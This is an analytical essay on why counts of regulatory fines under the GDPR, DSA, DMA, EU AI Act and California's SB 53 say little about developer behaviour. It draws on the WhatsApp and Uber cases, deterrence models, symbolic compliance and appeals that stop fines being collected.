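# Using enforcement statistics to judge whether technology regulation changes developer behaviour

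## What enforcement statistics count and which laws they come from

Enforcement statistics record how many complaints a regulator handled, how many investigations it opened, what orders it made and how much it fined. Regulators publish them regularly, often in an annual report. Journalists, legislators and companies use them to judge whether a technology law works, and often treat a large total in fines as proof that it does. But most people who ask whether a law works want to know about developer behaviour, meaning how developers design, test, release and monitor their products. Fines are actions by the regulator, and inferring developer behaviour from them takes several further steps.

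Most experience with enforcement statistics comes from laws on personal data and online platforms. Two laws on advanced AI, one in California and one in the EU, became enforceable in 2026, so similar statistics will soon appear for AI companies.

### The laws

Since May 2018 the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied to almost every organisation that handles the personal data of people in the EU, from small credit unions to Meta. Each country has a data protection authority that enforces it. When a company operates across borders, the authority in the country of its main EU establishment leads the case. For many large American platforms, that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

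Cookies fall under the EU's older ePrivacy rules, which require a website to get consent before storing most kinds of tracking file on a visitor's device. Each country writes these rules into its own law with its own maximum penalty, and its authority can enforce them without going through a lead authority. The French authority could therefore fine Google €325 million in September 2025 in a purely national case, which the European Data Protection Board's *Cookies and advertisements inserted between emails* summarises.

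The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, and deals with illegal content, advertising and the risks that platforms create. The European Commission supervises the very large ones and national authorities supervise the rest. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is effectively a competition law. It applies to a few very large platforms that the Commission designates as gatekeepers, and the Commission enforces it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for a repeated breach. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million for two breaches, the largest combined DMA penalty on a single gatekeeper so far, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Google fined €890 million for DMA breaches* (2026).

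The EU AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Providers must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and summarise their training data. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as carrying systemic risk, must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. These duties began in August 2025. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains that the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, and that models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

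The maximum fine for these providers is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The official text, published by the European Commission as *Article 101*, has no lower maximum for companies that ignore a request for information, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives one of 1% or €7.5 million.

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It binds "frontier developers", those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which is a policy on how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The state's Attorney General enforces the law in court, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. As worded in AGORA's *California SB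 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the penalty clause applies only to large developers.

For a company with a turnover of 10 billion, in euros or dollars, the maximum penalty is 400 million under the GDPR, 600 million under the DSA, 1 billion under the DMA, 300 million under the AI Act, and 1 million for each violation under SB 53, so these laws are unlikely to produce the same kind of statistics.

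### One case, from complaint to payment

After the GDPR took effect in 2018, people complained to the Irish authority that WhatsApp, the messaging service that Meta (then Facebook) owns, did not make clear what it did with their data. Some of them didn't use WhatsApp. A German authority raised the same concern.

Most complaints end without a formal decision. The Irish authority generally raises concerns directly with the organisation, according to the law firm Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026). Of the 208 cross-border complaints the authority concluded in 2025, 163 ended in an amicable settlement and six in a decision.

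WhatsApp's case followed the longer procedure, a formal inquiry, of which the authority notified the company on 10 December 2018. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities and settles their disputes, gives a dated account of what followed in *Binding decision 1/2021* (2021). According to the decision, the complaints prompted the inquiry, but the inquiry did not formally concern any of them, and the authority went on handling them separately. One grievance therefore led to entries under both complaints and inquiries, with nothing to connect them.

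An investigator exchanged information with WhatsApp, wrote a draft report in May 2019 and finished it that September. A separate decision-maker then spent about a year on drafts, to which WhatsApp replied twice. On 24 December 2020 the Irish authority sent its draft decision to its counterparts elsewhere in Europe, and eight of them objected. UNN's *EU's top court allows WhatsApp to appeal multi-million privacy fines*, citing Politico, reports that Ireland first proposed a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. The authorities could not agree, so the dispute went to the Board in June 2021, and the Board told Ireland to raise the fine. The final fine, set in August 2021 for the same conduct, was €225 million.

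The Data Protection Commission's *Decision concerning WhatsApp Ireland Ltd* combined the fine with a reprimand and an order to bring the company's data processing into compliance. That November, WhatsApp rewrote its European privacy policy to give more detail on what data it collects and why. It also told users, "This update does not change the way we operate our service" (quoted in Silicon Republic, *WhatsApp tweaks privacy policy following order from Irish data watchdog*).

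WhatsApp challenged the Board's decision at the EU's General Court, which dismissed the case in December 2022, ruling that WhatsApp could not challenge the decision there. In February 2026 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, reversed this ruling and sent the case back (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). More than seven years after the inquiry opened, the General Court still had not considered whether WhatsApp broke the rules.

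Under Irish law, nobody has to pay a fine from the Data Protection Commission until a court confirms it, and an appeal stops collection. In April 2026, the Commission's public list of fines still showed WhatsApp's €225 million fine as "Pending Appeal". In November 2026, Google appealed a €403 million fine for its handling of location data (The Irish Times, *Google challenges €403m fine over processing of user location data*, 2026).

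The WhatsApp record barely shows the request for information, a formal demand for documents or answers that carries penalties for false replies and, for some kinds of request, for not replying. Under the DSA, this request is a separate step, and often the first that outsiders hear of. The replies inform later steps. When the Commission opened proceedings against X, formerly Twitter, it relied partly on X's replies to such a request, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against X under the Digital Services Act*. Outsiders can rarely follow the reasoning that leads from one step to the next. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025), a case study of X, calls DSA enforcement substantially opaque because the Commission publishes so few of the legal documents.

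A case can also end with a request and no fine, so a count of fines would miss it. LinkedIn received a request after a civil society group complained about advertising that drew on sensitive personal data, and it then announced steps to comply (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024).

Figures are available for nearly every stage of the Irish Data Protection Commission's work in 2025. Those below come from its *Annual Report 2025* and list of fines, from the law firm Matheson, and from a summary by another law firm, Maples Group, titled *Spotlight on the Irish Data Protection Commission's Annual Report*.

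| Stage | Irish figure for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Report of a data breach | 6,521 received |
| Complaint | 2,569 formal complaints concluded |
| Informal contact | 1,222 supervision engagements; 163 amicable settlements of cross-border complaints |
| Formal investigation | 87 inquiries in progress at the end of the year |
| Provisional decision | 92 |
| Final decision | 10 |
| Fine | €530.8 million imposed |
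| Payment | about €20 million collected, for all years since 2018 |

The rows of the table cover different cases from different years, so the ten decisions are not the outcome of the 2,569 complaints. About two thirds of the complaints concluded in 2025 had arrived before 2025, and the €225 million in the 2021 total came from a 2018 inquiry. TikTok accounts for €530 million of the €530.8 million in fines for 2025, and the other three fines went to a university, an education board and a government department.

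The AI laws have their own versions of these stages. In Europe, the AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks that it calls technical compliance dialogues. If those fail, it can request information, evaluate the model, or demand that it be changed or withdrawn from the market. Before fining a provider, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The Court of Justice can later cancel, lower or raise the fine.

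In California the process can start with the developer, who must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The reports are exempt from public records law, but from January 2027 the office must publish an annual anonymised summary, which will be the first official count. The count will depend heavily on how the law defines an incident. For example, unauthorised access to a model's weights (the trained numbers that make the model work), including theft, counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

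### From the rule to the harm

The usual account of how a technology law does good has five steps: a rule exists, a regulator enforces it, companies comply on paper or in practice, developers behave differently as a result, and harm falls. Official statistics cover the second step, enforcement, but whether a law changes what developers do is a question about the fourth.

The WhatsApp case adds €225 million to the fine statistics, but by the company's own account it led to a better-written privacy policy and no change in how WhatsApp handled data. The LinkedIn case adds nothing to any total of fines, yet the company said it would change how it targets advertising. Two cases based on company announcements can't establish which pattern is more common, but they do rule out the assumption that the size of a fine tracks the size of the change.

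A company may also change before any regulator contacts it, because a deadline is coming or because it fears a penalty. That fear depends on the odds of detection as well as the size of the penalty. A company may instead comply without changing anything, because it already did what the rule requires. Compliance may not make the technology safer either. California's legislature wrote into SB 53 that the aim was more transparency, and that collective safety would depend in part on developers taking due care.

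### What makes a rule symbolic

A rule is symbolic for a company if the company's conduct under the rule (Y₁) is the same as its conduct would have been over the same period had the rule never existed (Y₀). Evidence could refute a claim that a rule is symbolic in this sense, whereas people who call a law symbolic often mean only that they find it weak. An outsider with enough access can observe Y₁, but nobody can observe Y₀, so researchers have to estimate it from something comparable, such as similar companies that the rule doesn't cover. A total of fines doesn't provide an estimate of Y₀.

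A rule's effect should be measured against what developers would have done without it, rather than what they did the year before. According to SB 53's own findings, the major AI developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, although not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. If every large developer had a framework online on the day the law took effect, they would all be complying with the duty to publish, but that would be almost no evidence that the law had changed anything. Unchanged conduct wouldn't prove that the law was only symbolic either, because without it some developers might have weakened or dropped their frameworks under competitive pressure, and a before-and-after comparison wouldn't show that. The law makes such backtracking harder, because a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification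 within 30 days, and breaking its own framework is a violation.

Whether the GDPR "worked" on WhatsApp also depends on which conduct one has in mind. The rules that the Irish authority applied concern what a company tells people about their data. They plainly changed the text of the privacy policy, which WhatsApp rewrote under an order, but they may well have been symbolic for what WhatsApp does with the data, if one takes the company at its word.

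A company complies symbolically when it adopts the documents and offices a rule requires but leaves its underlying practice unchanged. A rule can be symbolic for a company without symbolic compliance, if the company sincerely does everything required but would have done so anyway. Even when a rule changes practice at most companies, one company may still produce only documents. Christoph worries that the AI Act could produce paperwork that meets the legal requirement without yielding safety information anyone can act on. If that happened, the AI Office could still report that it had sent its requests, received answers and found no reason to fine anyone.

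## Why the same number of fines can mean obedience or neglect

A year without fines from the AI Office could also mean that providers obeyed the law because they expected the regulator to catch violations. Ten or a hundred fines would be just as ambiguous.

### Ten fines in two countries

The standard model of deterrence (the reduction in violations caused by the prospect of a penalty) comes from a 1968 article by the economist Gary Becker. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), a reprint of that article, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. A company that cares only about average profit therefore violates a rule when its gain, usually the cost it saves by not complying, exceeds the expected penalty p × f, where p is the chance that a violation is punished and f is the size of the penalty.

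Public debate is mostly about f, the size of the fine. *EU General Data Protection Regulation Sanctions in Theory and in Practice* (Voss and Bouthinon-Dumas, 2021) recounts that the French data protection authority fined Google €150,000 in 2014, the most it could fine a company at the time. The EU's justice commissioner calculated that this was 0.0003% of Google's worldwide turnover and called it pocket money. The GDPR raised the maximum enormously, but the expected fine is still small if p, the probability of being fined, is tiny, and nobody publishes p.

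The number of fines in a year is:

fines = firms × share of firms that violate × chance that a violation is detected and punished

In a hypothetical industry of 1,000 firms, violating a rule would gain a firm €2 million on average, and the fine is €20 million. Of these firms, 500 would gain €0.2 million each, 450 would gain €2 million each and 50 would gain €20 million each.

Two hypothetical countries each have 1,000 firms and fine violators €20 million. In the strict country, the regulator punishes 20% of violations, so the expected penalty is €4 million. Only the 50 firms with the most to gain violate, and the regulator fines ten of them. In the lax country, the regulator punishes 2% of violations, so the expected penalty is €0.4 million. There, 500 firms violate, and the regulator again fines ten. Both regulators report ten fines totalling €200 million, although 5% of firms break the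 law in the strict country and half do in the lax one.

| | Strict country | Lax country | Country with rare, huge fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a violation is punished | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Fine | €20m | €20m | €200m |
| Expected penalty | €4m | €0.4m | €4m |
| Firms that violate | 50 | 500 | 50 |
| Fines in the year | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total fined | €200m | €200m | €200m |

The last column follows from Becker's argument that, if offenders respond only to the product p × f, a government can save money on detection by catching fewer of them and punishing each more harshly. One large fine would then deter as well as ten fines a tenth of its size. In practice the large fine might deter less, because people with experience of the courts tend to think that the odds of punishment matter more than its severity. Becker shows that this would be true of offenders who like risk.

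Trends in fines are no easier to interpret. If the lax regulator raises its detection rate from 2% to 5%, fines rise from 10 to 25 but no firm changes its behaviour, because the expected penalty of €1 million is still less than the 450 middling firms gain from violating the rules. If a regulator raises its detection rate from 9% to 20%, violators drop from 500 to 50 and fines fall from 45 to 10.

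Anyone who knew the detection rate, meaning the share of violations a regulator catches, could estimate the number of violators from the number of fines. But a regulator can't know that rate unless it also knows how many violations it missed.

Knowing the regulator's budget wouldn't help either. Suppose each regulator has enough staff for ten cases a year. With 50 violators, each has a 20% chance of being punished, which keeps the number of violators at 50. With 500 violators, the chance is only 2%, and the number stays at 500. The strict and lax countries could therefore have the same law, maximum fine and staff. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) reaches this result in a formal model. In the model, prosecution costs the regulator money, so harsh threats are credible only while there are few violators. If firms sometimes make mistakes, an industry can move by accident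 from one stable state to the other.

Deterrence also depends on what companies believe p to be. Some companies estimate their risk from past enforcement, according to ESSEC Knowledge's *GDPR Compliance in Light of Heavier Sanctions to Come* (2020), so publishing a count of fines can change behaviour. Others overestimate the risk. In the GDPR's first two years, companies reported so many data breaches unnecessarily that they overburdened the authorities, so at least part of the count of breach reports measured caution.

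### Obedience with hardly any fines

In Becker's model, violations should be widespread when fines are rare and small. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington pointed out that American pollution control did not seem to work that way. Regulators seldom inspected most plants and seldom fined the violations they found, yet they thought that plants complied much of the time. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes 2000), a survey of this research, reports that in an average year Connecticut issued about 800 notices of violation and imposed 21 penalties, which averaged $221. The penalties came to less than six dollars per notice. Economists later called this puzzle the Harrington paradox.

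Harrington's own explanation was targeting. The regulator sorts firms into a trusted group and a watched group based on their record. It rarely inspects the trusted group and punishes its violations lightly, but moves any violator it catches there into the watched group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. A firm can leave the watched group only if an inspector finds it complying.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested this with 114 students. Players in the trusted group faced a 20% chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars, while those in the watched group faced a 50% chance and a fine of 300. In one version, complying cost 200 per round, which was more than the expected fine even in the watched group (150), so it never paid over a single round. But the game lasted ten rounds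 on average, and a watched player whom an inspector found complying had a 90% chance of release into the trusted group. On these figures, a watched player who never complies can expect to lose 1,500 over the whole game, while one who complies until release and then goes back to cheating can expect to lose about 880.

So a firm's best plan is to cheat while the regulator trusts it and comply while it is being watched. Watched firms comply mostly for the chance to be trusted again. In the simplest version of the theory, which Heyes sets out, the regulator doesn't punish first violations and watched firms always comply. The regulator therefore never collects a fine, even though firms comply a good part of the time.

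The students behaved roughly this way, but less sharply than the theory predicts. They complied 11% of the time when trusted and 63% when watched, whereas fully rational players would have complied 0% and 100% of the time. There is less evidence from the field. Cason and Gangadharan cite a study of American pulp and paper mills, where regulators inspected violators more often for the next quarter or two, and a study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, where inspections slightly deterred later violations. Harrington's result also depends heavily on all firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their compliance costs, as Raymond (1999) showed in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*.

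A rival explanation is that regulators bargain. In *Regulatory dealing* (Heyes and Rickman, 1999), the regulator tolerates violations in one area in return for compliance in another. Suppose a company has two plants, compliance costs 15 at each, and the maximum fine is 10 per plant. A regulator that punishes every violation gets no compliance, because the company would rather pay 20 in fines than spend 30 on compliance. If the regulator offers to ignore one plant in return for compliance at the other, the company will spend 15 to avoid 20 in fines. One plant then complies, and no fines appear in the statistics.

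Companies may also have reasons to comply that fine statistics don't capture. Heyes cites a study in which American companies lost 0.43% of their stock market value in the week they settled an environmental case. For all but the smallest companies, that loss was far larger than the fine. Some managers also want to obey the law, and *Certainty of Punishment* cites evidence that explicit threats and coercive enforcement can reduce compliance, possibly by crowding out that motive.

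The most damaging criticism is that there may be no paradox to explain. In *A dissolving paradox*, Nyborg and Telle (2004) traced the evidence for high compliance and found that later papers mostly cited Harrington or his sources, while some studies that measured violations found rates well above 50%. They then looked at Norway, which at first seems to fit the paradox. Inspectors visited the larger polluters about once every 27 months and considered prosecution after only about 3% of inspections, yet serious, lasting violations were rare.

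Inspectors found some violation in 79% of inspections and a major one in 12%. The authority normally sent a warning letter and took no further action if the firm fixed the problem. If the firm didn't, it faced a real risk of prosecution, and nearly every firm that the authority formally accused received a criminal penalty. So firms committed minor violations freely, since these usually brought only a warning, but seldom let serious ones continue, roughly as Becker would have predicted. The published version, *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2006), concludes that unexpectedly high compliance is a hypothesis, not an established fact.

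This seems right to me as a reading of their data, with the reservation that it covers one country.

 Either way, a low count of prosecutions in Norway went with two opposite kinds of conduct at the same time.

The threat of a fine can matter most where fines are rarest. In a study of the US Clean Water Act, Shimshack and Ward (2018) estimated that one more sanction deters ten times as many violations when regulators aim it at firms that seldom violate. A threat against these firms takes few resources to maintain because regulators seldom have to carry it out, though the firms are no more sensitive to punishment than others.

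### Compliance that companies define for themselves

Becker and Harrington both assume that everyone knows what a violation is. But the Civil Rights Act, which the American sociologist Lauren Edelman studied, banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it. Employers therefore had to work out the meaning and measure their own compliance, as Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* explains in a summary of her 1992 article.

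Employers responded with visible measures, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures. They signal that an employer takes the law seriously, whether or not they affect whom it hires and promotes. In her account, employers rely on them most when a law is vague, regulates procedures more than results and is weakly enforced. Personnel managers and lawyers spread the same solutions among employers, until people understand compliance as having the right office.

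Courts can come to share that understanding. A judge can check whether an employer has the usual grievance procedure more easily than review thousands of promotion decisions. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that employers could defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing both that they had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use the remedies available. Edelman worried that courts would credit such procedures without asking whether they worked. The procedures may still do some good, and the people hired to run them may push for real change.

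Regulators also have practical reasons to look at structures. Nyborg and Telle explain that Norwegian pollution inspectors concentrated on firms' routines and equipment because emissions can legally fluctuate, so a measurement on the day of a visit proves little. The inspectors also believed that poor routines made future damage more likely. But the more an inspector relies on what a company can arrange in advance, the stronger the company's incentive to arrange it. Heyes describes "sanitized areas", clean but useless parts of a plant that lower the odds of an inspector finding a violation. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage such concealment, and more thorough ones discourage it.

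Symbolic compliance reduces fines by making violations less likely to be detected, and the violations can continue as before. California's SB 53 is vulnerable to this problem because each large AI developer writes the safety framework that the state holds it to.

### What a valid test needs

Comparing fines with violations across companies doesn't show whether fines work, because each affects the other. Fines may reduce violations, but violations also attract inspectors and fines. When a Norwegian inspector recommended closer attention to a firm, the next visit came about 240 days sooner. Heyes cites a study of American steel plants which found that more enforcement led to more compliance, and more compliance led to less enforcement. A simple correlation mixes these two effects, so the most heavily fined companies could be the worst offenders even if the law works well.

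One remedy is to measure conduct without relying on the regulator's case files. An outsider who checked 100 randomly chosen firms in each invented country would find about 5 violators in the strict one and 50 in the lax one. Official compliance rates are a poor substitute, since regulators usually list a firm as compliant until they prove it isn't. In 1979 the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, estimated that only 3% of the air pollution sources listed as fully compliant with the limits actually were.

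An independent measurement shows how companies behave, but not whether enforcement is the reason. Testing that requires enforcement to vary for reasons unrelated to the companies' conduct, and the cleanest way to arrange this is by lottery.

*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports such an experiment. In 2007 Norway began to enforce its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods, which it had barely policed before. The rules covered about 2,000 importers, and the authority chose at random which ones to audit. Inspectors visited some of these firms, and the others filled in the same form themselves. Violations turned up at 54% of the firms inspectors visited and 30% of those that audited themselves. Because the visited firms were chosen at random, the gap shows how much firms leave out when they report on themselves, whether through evasion or ignorance.

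Of the firms audited the year before, 26% committed violations, compared with 41% of the rest. This effect of enforcement on the company it targets is called specific deterrence. A letter warning firms of more audits had no effect, which Telle attributes to the authority's habit of starting with a warning. The authority judged firms from the same forms each time, so some of the improvement among audited firms may come from how they filled them in.

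Few regulators use lotteries, so researchers usually look for natural experiments, such as rules that differ between states or change from year to year.

### When the count becomes the target

The number of fines becomes weaker evidence once legislators or journalists start to judge the regulator by it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure loses its value when it becomes a target.

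In the invented industry, a regulator that punishes 9% of violations reports 45 fines while half of all firms break the rule. If it punishes 20%, the 450 middling firms obey, so it reports only ten fines and appears less active. A regulator that wanted the most fines for its effort would punish just under 10% of violations, because at 10% those 450 firms would start to obey.

Targets also affect which cases a regulator takes. A target for the number of fines favours ten simple cases against small companies over one inquiry that takes years, like the one into WhatsApp, while a target for the total amount fined favours one enormous fine, even if an appeal stops its collection. Either target would steer a regulator away from companies that seldom violate the rules, where Shimshack and Ward found that sanctions deter most.

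Evidence that targets drive enforcement choices is mostly anecdotal. In the 1990s, the libertarian Cato Institute argued that the US Environmental Protection Agency's demand for ever larger fines could be counterproductive. Its example was a family-owned sawmill in Oregon, one of the first 24 firms the agency's new head went after. The sawmill's foreman had dumped waste in an unused vault, and the company found out eight years later. One case from a critic of regulation can't show how often this happens.

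If every firm counts as compliant until somebody proves otherwise, a regulator judged by its compliance rate is tempted to inspect less, because that is the easiest way to keep the rate high. The share of violations found in randomly chosen inspections would be harder to manipulate, because the regulator wouldn't be picking the cases.

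## Counts of data protection fines, and how much of them survives

European authorities imposed about €1.2 billion in GDPR fines in 2025, roughly as much as the year before, bringing the total since May 2018 to about €7.1 billion. These figures come from the law firm DLA Piper's annual *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026). Annual fines were higher in the year that began in late January 2023, at €1.78 billion, according to DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and Data Breach Report 2024* (2024).

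DLA Piper can count only fines that become public, and some authorities keep theirs confidential. Its French figure may also include cookie fines, which fall under the ePrivacy rules. *Numbers and Figures* (2026), by the law firm CMS, counts 2,685 fines totalling about €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026. The €746 million fine that Luxembourg imposed on Amazon in 2021 probably accounts for most of the €1 billion gap between the two firms' totals. DLA Piper included it in January 2026, a court annulled it in March, and it is missing from the list of the ten largest fines that CMS published in May.

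### The large fines of 2026

In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824.99 million, the second-largest GDPR fine ever (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*). The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* gives the authority's findings. Uber's software deactivated drivers' accounts temporarily over suspected fraud or poor reviews, and permanently if the reviews stayed poor. The GDPR restricts such decisions when no human takes part in them. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped the violations and appealed against the fine.

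In September, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) fined Google €403 million over how it handled location data. The Commission opened the inquiry in February 2020, after complaints from consumer groups, and examined Google's conduct from May 2018 to February 2020. It gave Google six months to bring its processing into compliance.

Together these two fines come to €1.23 billion, about as much as all European authorities imposed in 2025. A chart of fines by year will therefore show a high total for 2026, but the conduct the two authorities examined is four to eight years old, so the total doesn't measure how companies behaved in 2026. Uber's change also came before its fine, and it isn't clear from the published summary whether the complaints, the investigation or something else prompted it.

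### Ten fines and two thirds of the money

The ten largest fines on CMS's list total €4.2 billion. They make up 0.4% of the fines but 69% of the money. The average fine is €2.28 million, or about €0.7 million without those ten. Ireland issued nine of the ten, and all ten were against large technology companies.

A median would describe the ordinary fine better than an average, but a Europe-wide median would be hard to interpret because it would depend heavily on which fines each country publishes. CMS points out that some countries publish fines of a few hundred euros while others seem to publish only large ones. The Irish Data Protection Commission lists every fine it has imposed, so a median for Ireland avoids this problem. In April 2026, its *Fines* listed 35 fines with a mean of about €115 million, more than 900 times the median of €125,000.

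The total value of fines in a year depends mostly on whether a very large case finished that year, so it is of almost no use for judging the risk to a hospital, a credit union or a software firm with fifty staff. The number of fines matters more for them, but one company can account for many of those fines. CMS notes that a single Spanish telecoms provider has received more than 100, over 80 of them from the Spanish authority. So many repeat fines suggest that the earlier ones did not deter the company. But a company with a very large number of customers will probably commit some violations however careful it is, and without a count of violations per customer nobody can tell whether this one improved.

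### How many cases end in a fine

The most quoted figure on the frequency of fines comes from *Only 1.3% of cases before EU DPAs result in a fine* (2025), by the privacy campaign group noyb. Using European Data Protection Board statistics for 2018 to 2023, noyb divided the number of fines by the number of complaints plus the investigations that authorities began themselves. National rates ranged from 0.03% in the Netherlands to 6.84% in Slovakia. noyb interprets the result as a failure to enforce the law. It is an interested party, since it files many complaints and attributes almost 40% of all the money fined in those years to its own litigation, but the arithmetic is simple and the data are official.

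noyb's 1.3% could be higher or lower than p, the chance that a violation leads to a punishment, depending on how many complaints are unfounded and how many violations go unreported. Suppose companies commit 10,000 violations, of which 1,000 lead to a complaint, and people also make 1,000 complaints about legal conduct. If the authority imposes 26 fines, 1.3% of complaints end in a fine, but the authority has punished 2.6% of the reported violations and only 0.26% of all violations.

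The share of cases that end in a fine also depends on when cases are counted and how complaints are grouped. Google's location inquiry, which the Irish authority opened in 2020, counts as a case without a fine in noyb's figures because the fine came in 2026. If an authority logged each of the 171 Uber drivers' complaints separately, the large fine Uber received would count as a success rate of 0.6%.

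noyb compares the Spanish authority's 378 fines in 2022, from 15,128 complaints, with the 3.7 million speeding tickets that Spain issued in the same year. This is a good line but a weak comparison. A speed camera measures the violation itself, while a complaint is one person's belief that a violation happened. The comparison would also need the number of drivers who sped, which nobody has.

A stronger objection is that many cases end with the company correcting its conduct and no fine. According to CMS, the Swedish authority tends to use consultation, reprimands and warnings before it fines anyone. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes two AI cases in which the Irish authority changed a company's conduct without a fine. In June 2024, after the authority intervened, Meta paused its plan to train language models on Europeans' public Facebook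 and Instagram posts. It resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and technical steps to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the authority went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its chatbot Grok on European users' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

noyb's reply would be that most cases without a fine look nothing like these. In its experience, authorities drag cases out for years and then close them with a settlement or dismiss them. The dispute turns on what the settlements contain. An amicable settlement, which is how most cross-border complaints in Ireland end, may mean only that one person finally received a copy of their data, while everyone else's requests still go unanswered. To tell the two apart, someone would have to check how the company treats other people after a settlement, and a count of settlements can't do that.

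### From announcement to payment

The Irish list also records what became of each fine. Sorted by status, the 35 fines look like this:

| Status in April 2026 | Fines | Total | Median fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under appeal | 12 | €4,018 million | €287.5 million |
| Collected | 21 | €20.1 million | €75,000 |
| Awaiting confirmation by a court | 2 | €0.13 million | €64,000 |

Small fines mostly get paid, but large ones mostly go to court, and no Irish fine above €17 million has yet led to any payment. Of the €20.1 million collected, €17 million came from one fine on Meta. Most of the rest came from private companies, especially Bank of Ireland. Public bodies such as universities, county councils and the child and family agency paid 11 of the 21 collected fines, but only about €0.74 million in total. The authority passes the money to the Irish Exchequer, so that €0.74 million stayed within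 the state. The Google fine has raised the total imposed to about €4.5 billion, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

Even an uncontested fine can wait a long time for a court to confirm it. A €29,500 fine imposed on Sligo County Council in November 2024 was still awaiting confirmation in April 2026. Contested fines take much longer. The authority fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, and two years later the case had reached Ireland's highest court, but only on preliminary issues (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court to hear appeal on preliminary issues arising in LinkedIn challenge*, 2026). Orders to change conduct can also be undone. In June 2026 the authority was reconsidering its ban on TikTok's data transfers after a court ruling (The Irish Times, *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*, 2026).

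Courts and regulators reduce some fines. In 2020 a court in Bonn reduced a €9.6 million fine on the German telecoms company 1&1 because it was unreasonably high, and the British regulator cut two of its proposed fines, one by 90% and the other by 80%. DLA Piper concluded in an early survey that "it often pays to appeal".

Other fines are annulled, and Amazon's is the largest of these so far. Luxembourg's authority fined the company €746 million in 2021 over its targeted advertising and ordered it to change its practices. A first court upheld the decision in March 2025. A year later a higher court annulled the fine because the EU's Court of Justice had since developed its case law, which now required the authority to examine whether Amazon had been at fault, for instance through negligence. But the higher court agreed with nearly all of the authority's analysis of the violations, according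 to the authority's own statement (CNPD, 2026). Amazon had also complied with the order before the hearing, so the court had nothing left to decide on that point. The authority must now reassess the penalty and could impose a new fine.

This one judgment cuts DLA Piper's total by about a tenth. It did not affect Amazon's advertising, which the company had already changed. WhatsApp's fine, by contrast, is still in the statistics, although the company said that its service worked as before.

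For a company deciding whether to comply, the expected penalty from Becker's model needs two more terms. If s is the chance that a fine survives in court, t the number of years before payment and r the company's yearly return on its money, then:

expected penalty = p × s × f ÷ (1 + r)^t

A fine of €100 million with a 70% chance of survival, paid after seven years, costs about €50 million on the day the regulator announces it, assuming a 5% annual return and no interest on the fine. The 70% is an assumption, because most of the largest fines are still in court and nobody can yet estimate s for them. The formula also leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and the cost of obeying the order that usually comes with the fine.

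### The Italian fine on OpenAI

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted against OpenAI twice, first with a temporary ban and later with a fine. On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy, and OpenAI suspended the service there. The Garante suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered a set of changes. Within weeks, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum article, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let people opt out of having their data used for training and added an age verification system. In its author's view, none of this would have happened voluntarily. The timing makes that plausible, though nobody observed what OpenAI would have done otherwise.

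In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and websites. It found that OpenAI had not reported the March 2023 breach to it, had not identified a legal basis for training on personal data before it began, had informed people poorly and had launched without age checks. By the authority's account, OpenAI had changed the product after the April 2023 order but never ran the information campaign that the order required, so even this successful intervention had mixed results.

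OpenAI appealed on ten grounds. In March 2025 the Rome court suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full €15 million. This is stricter than in Ireland, where an appeal alone blocks collection. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision on the first ground alone, which concerned jurisdiction (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

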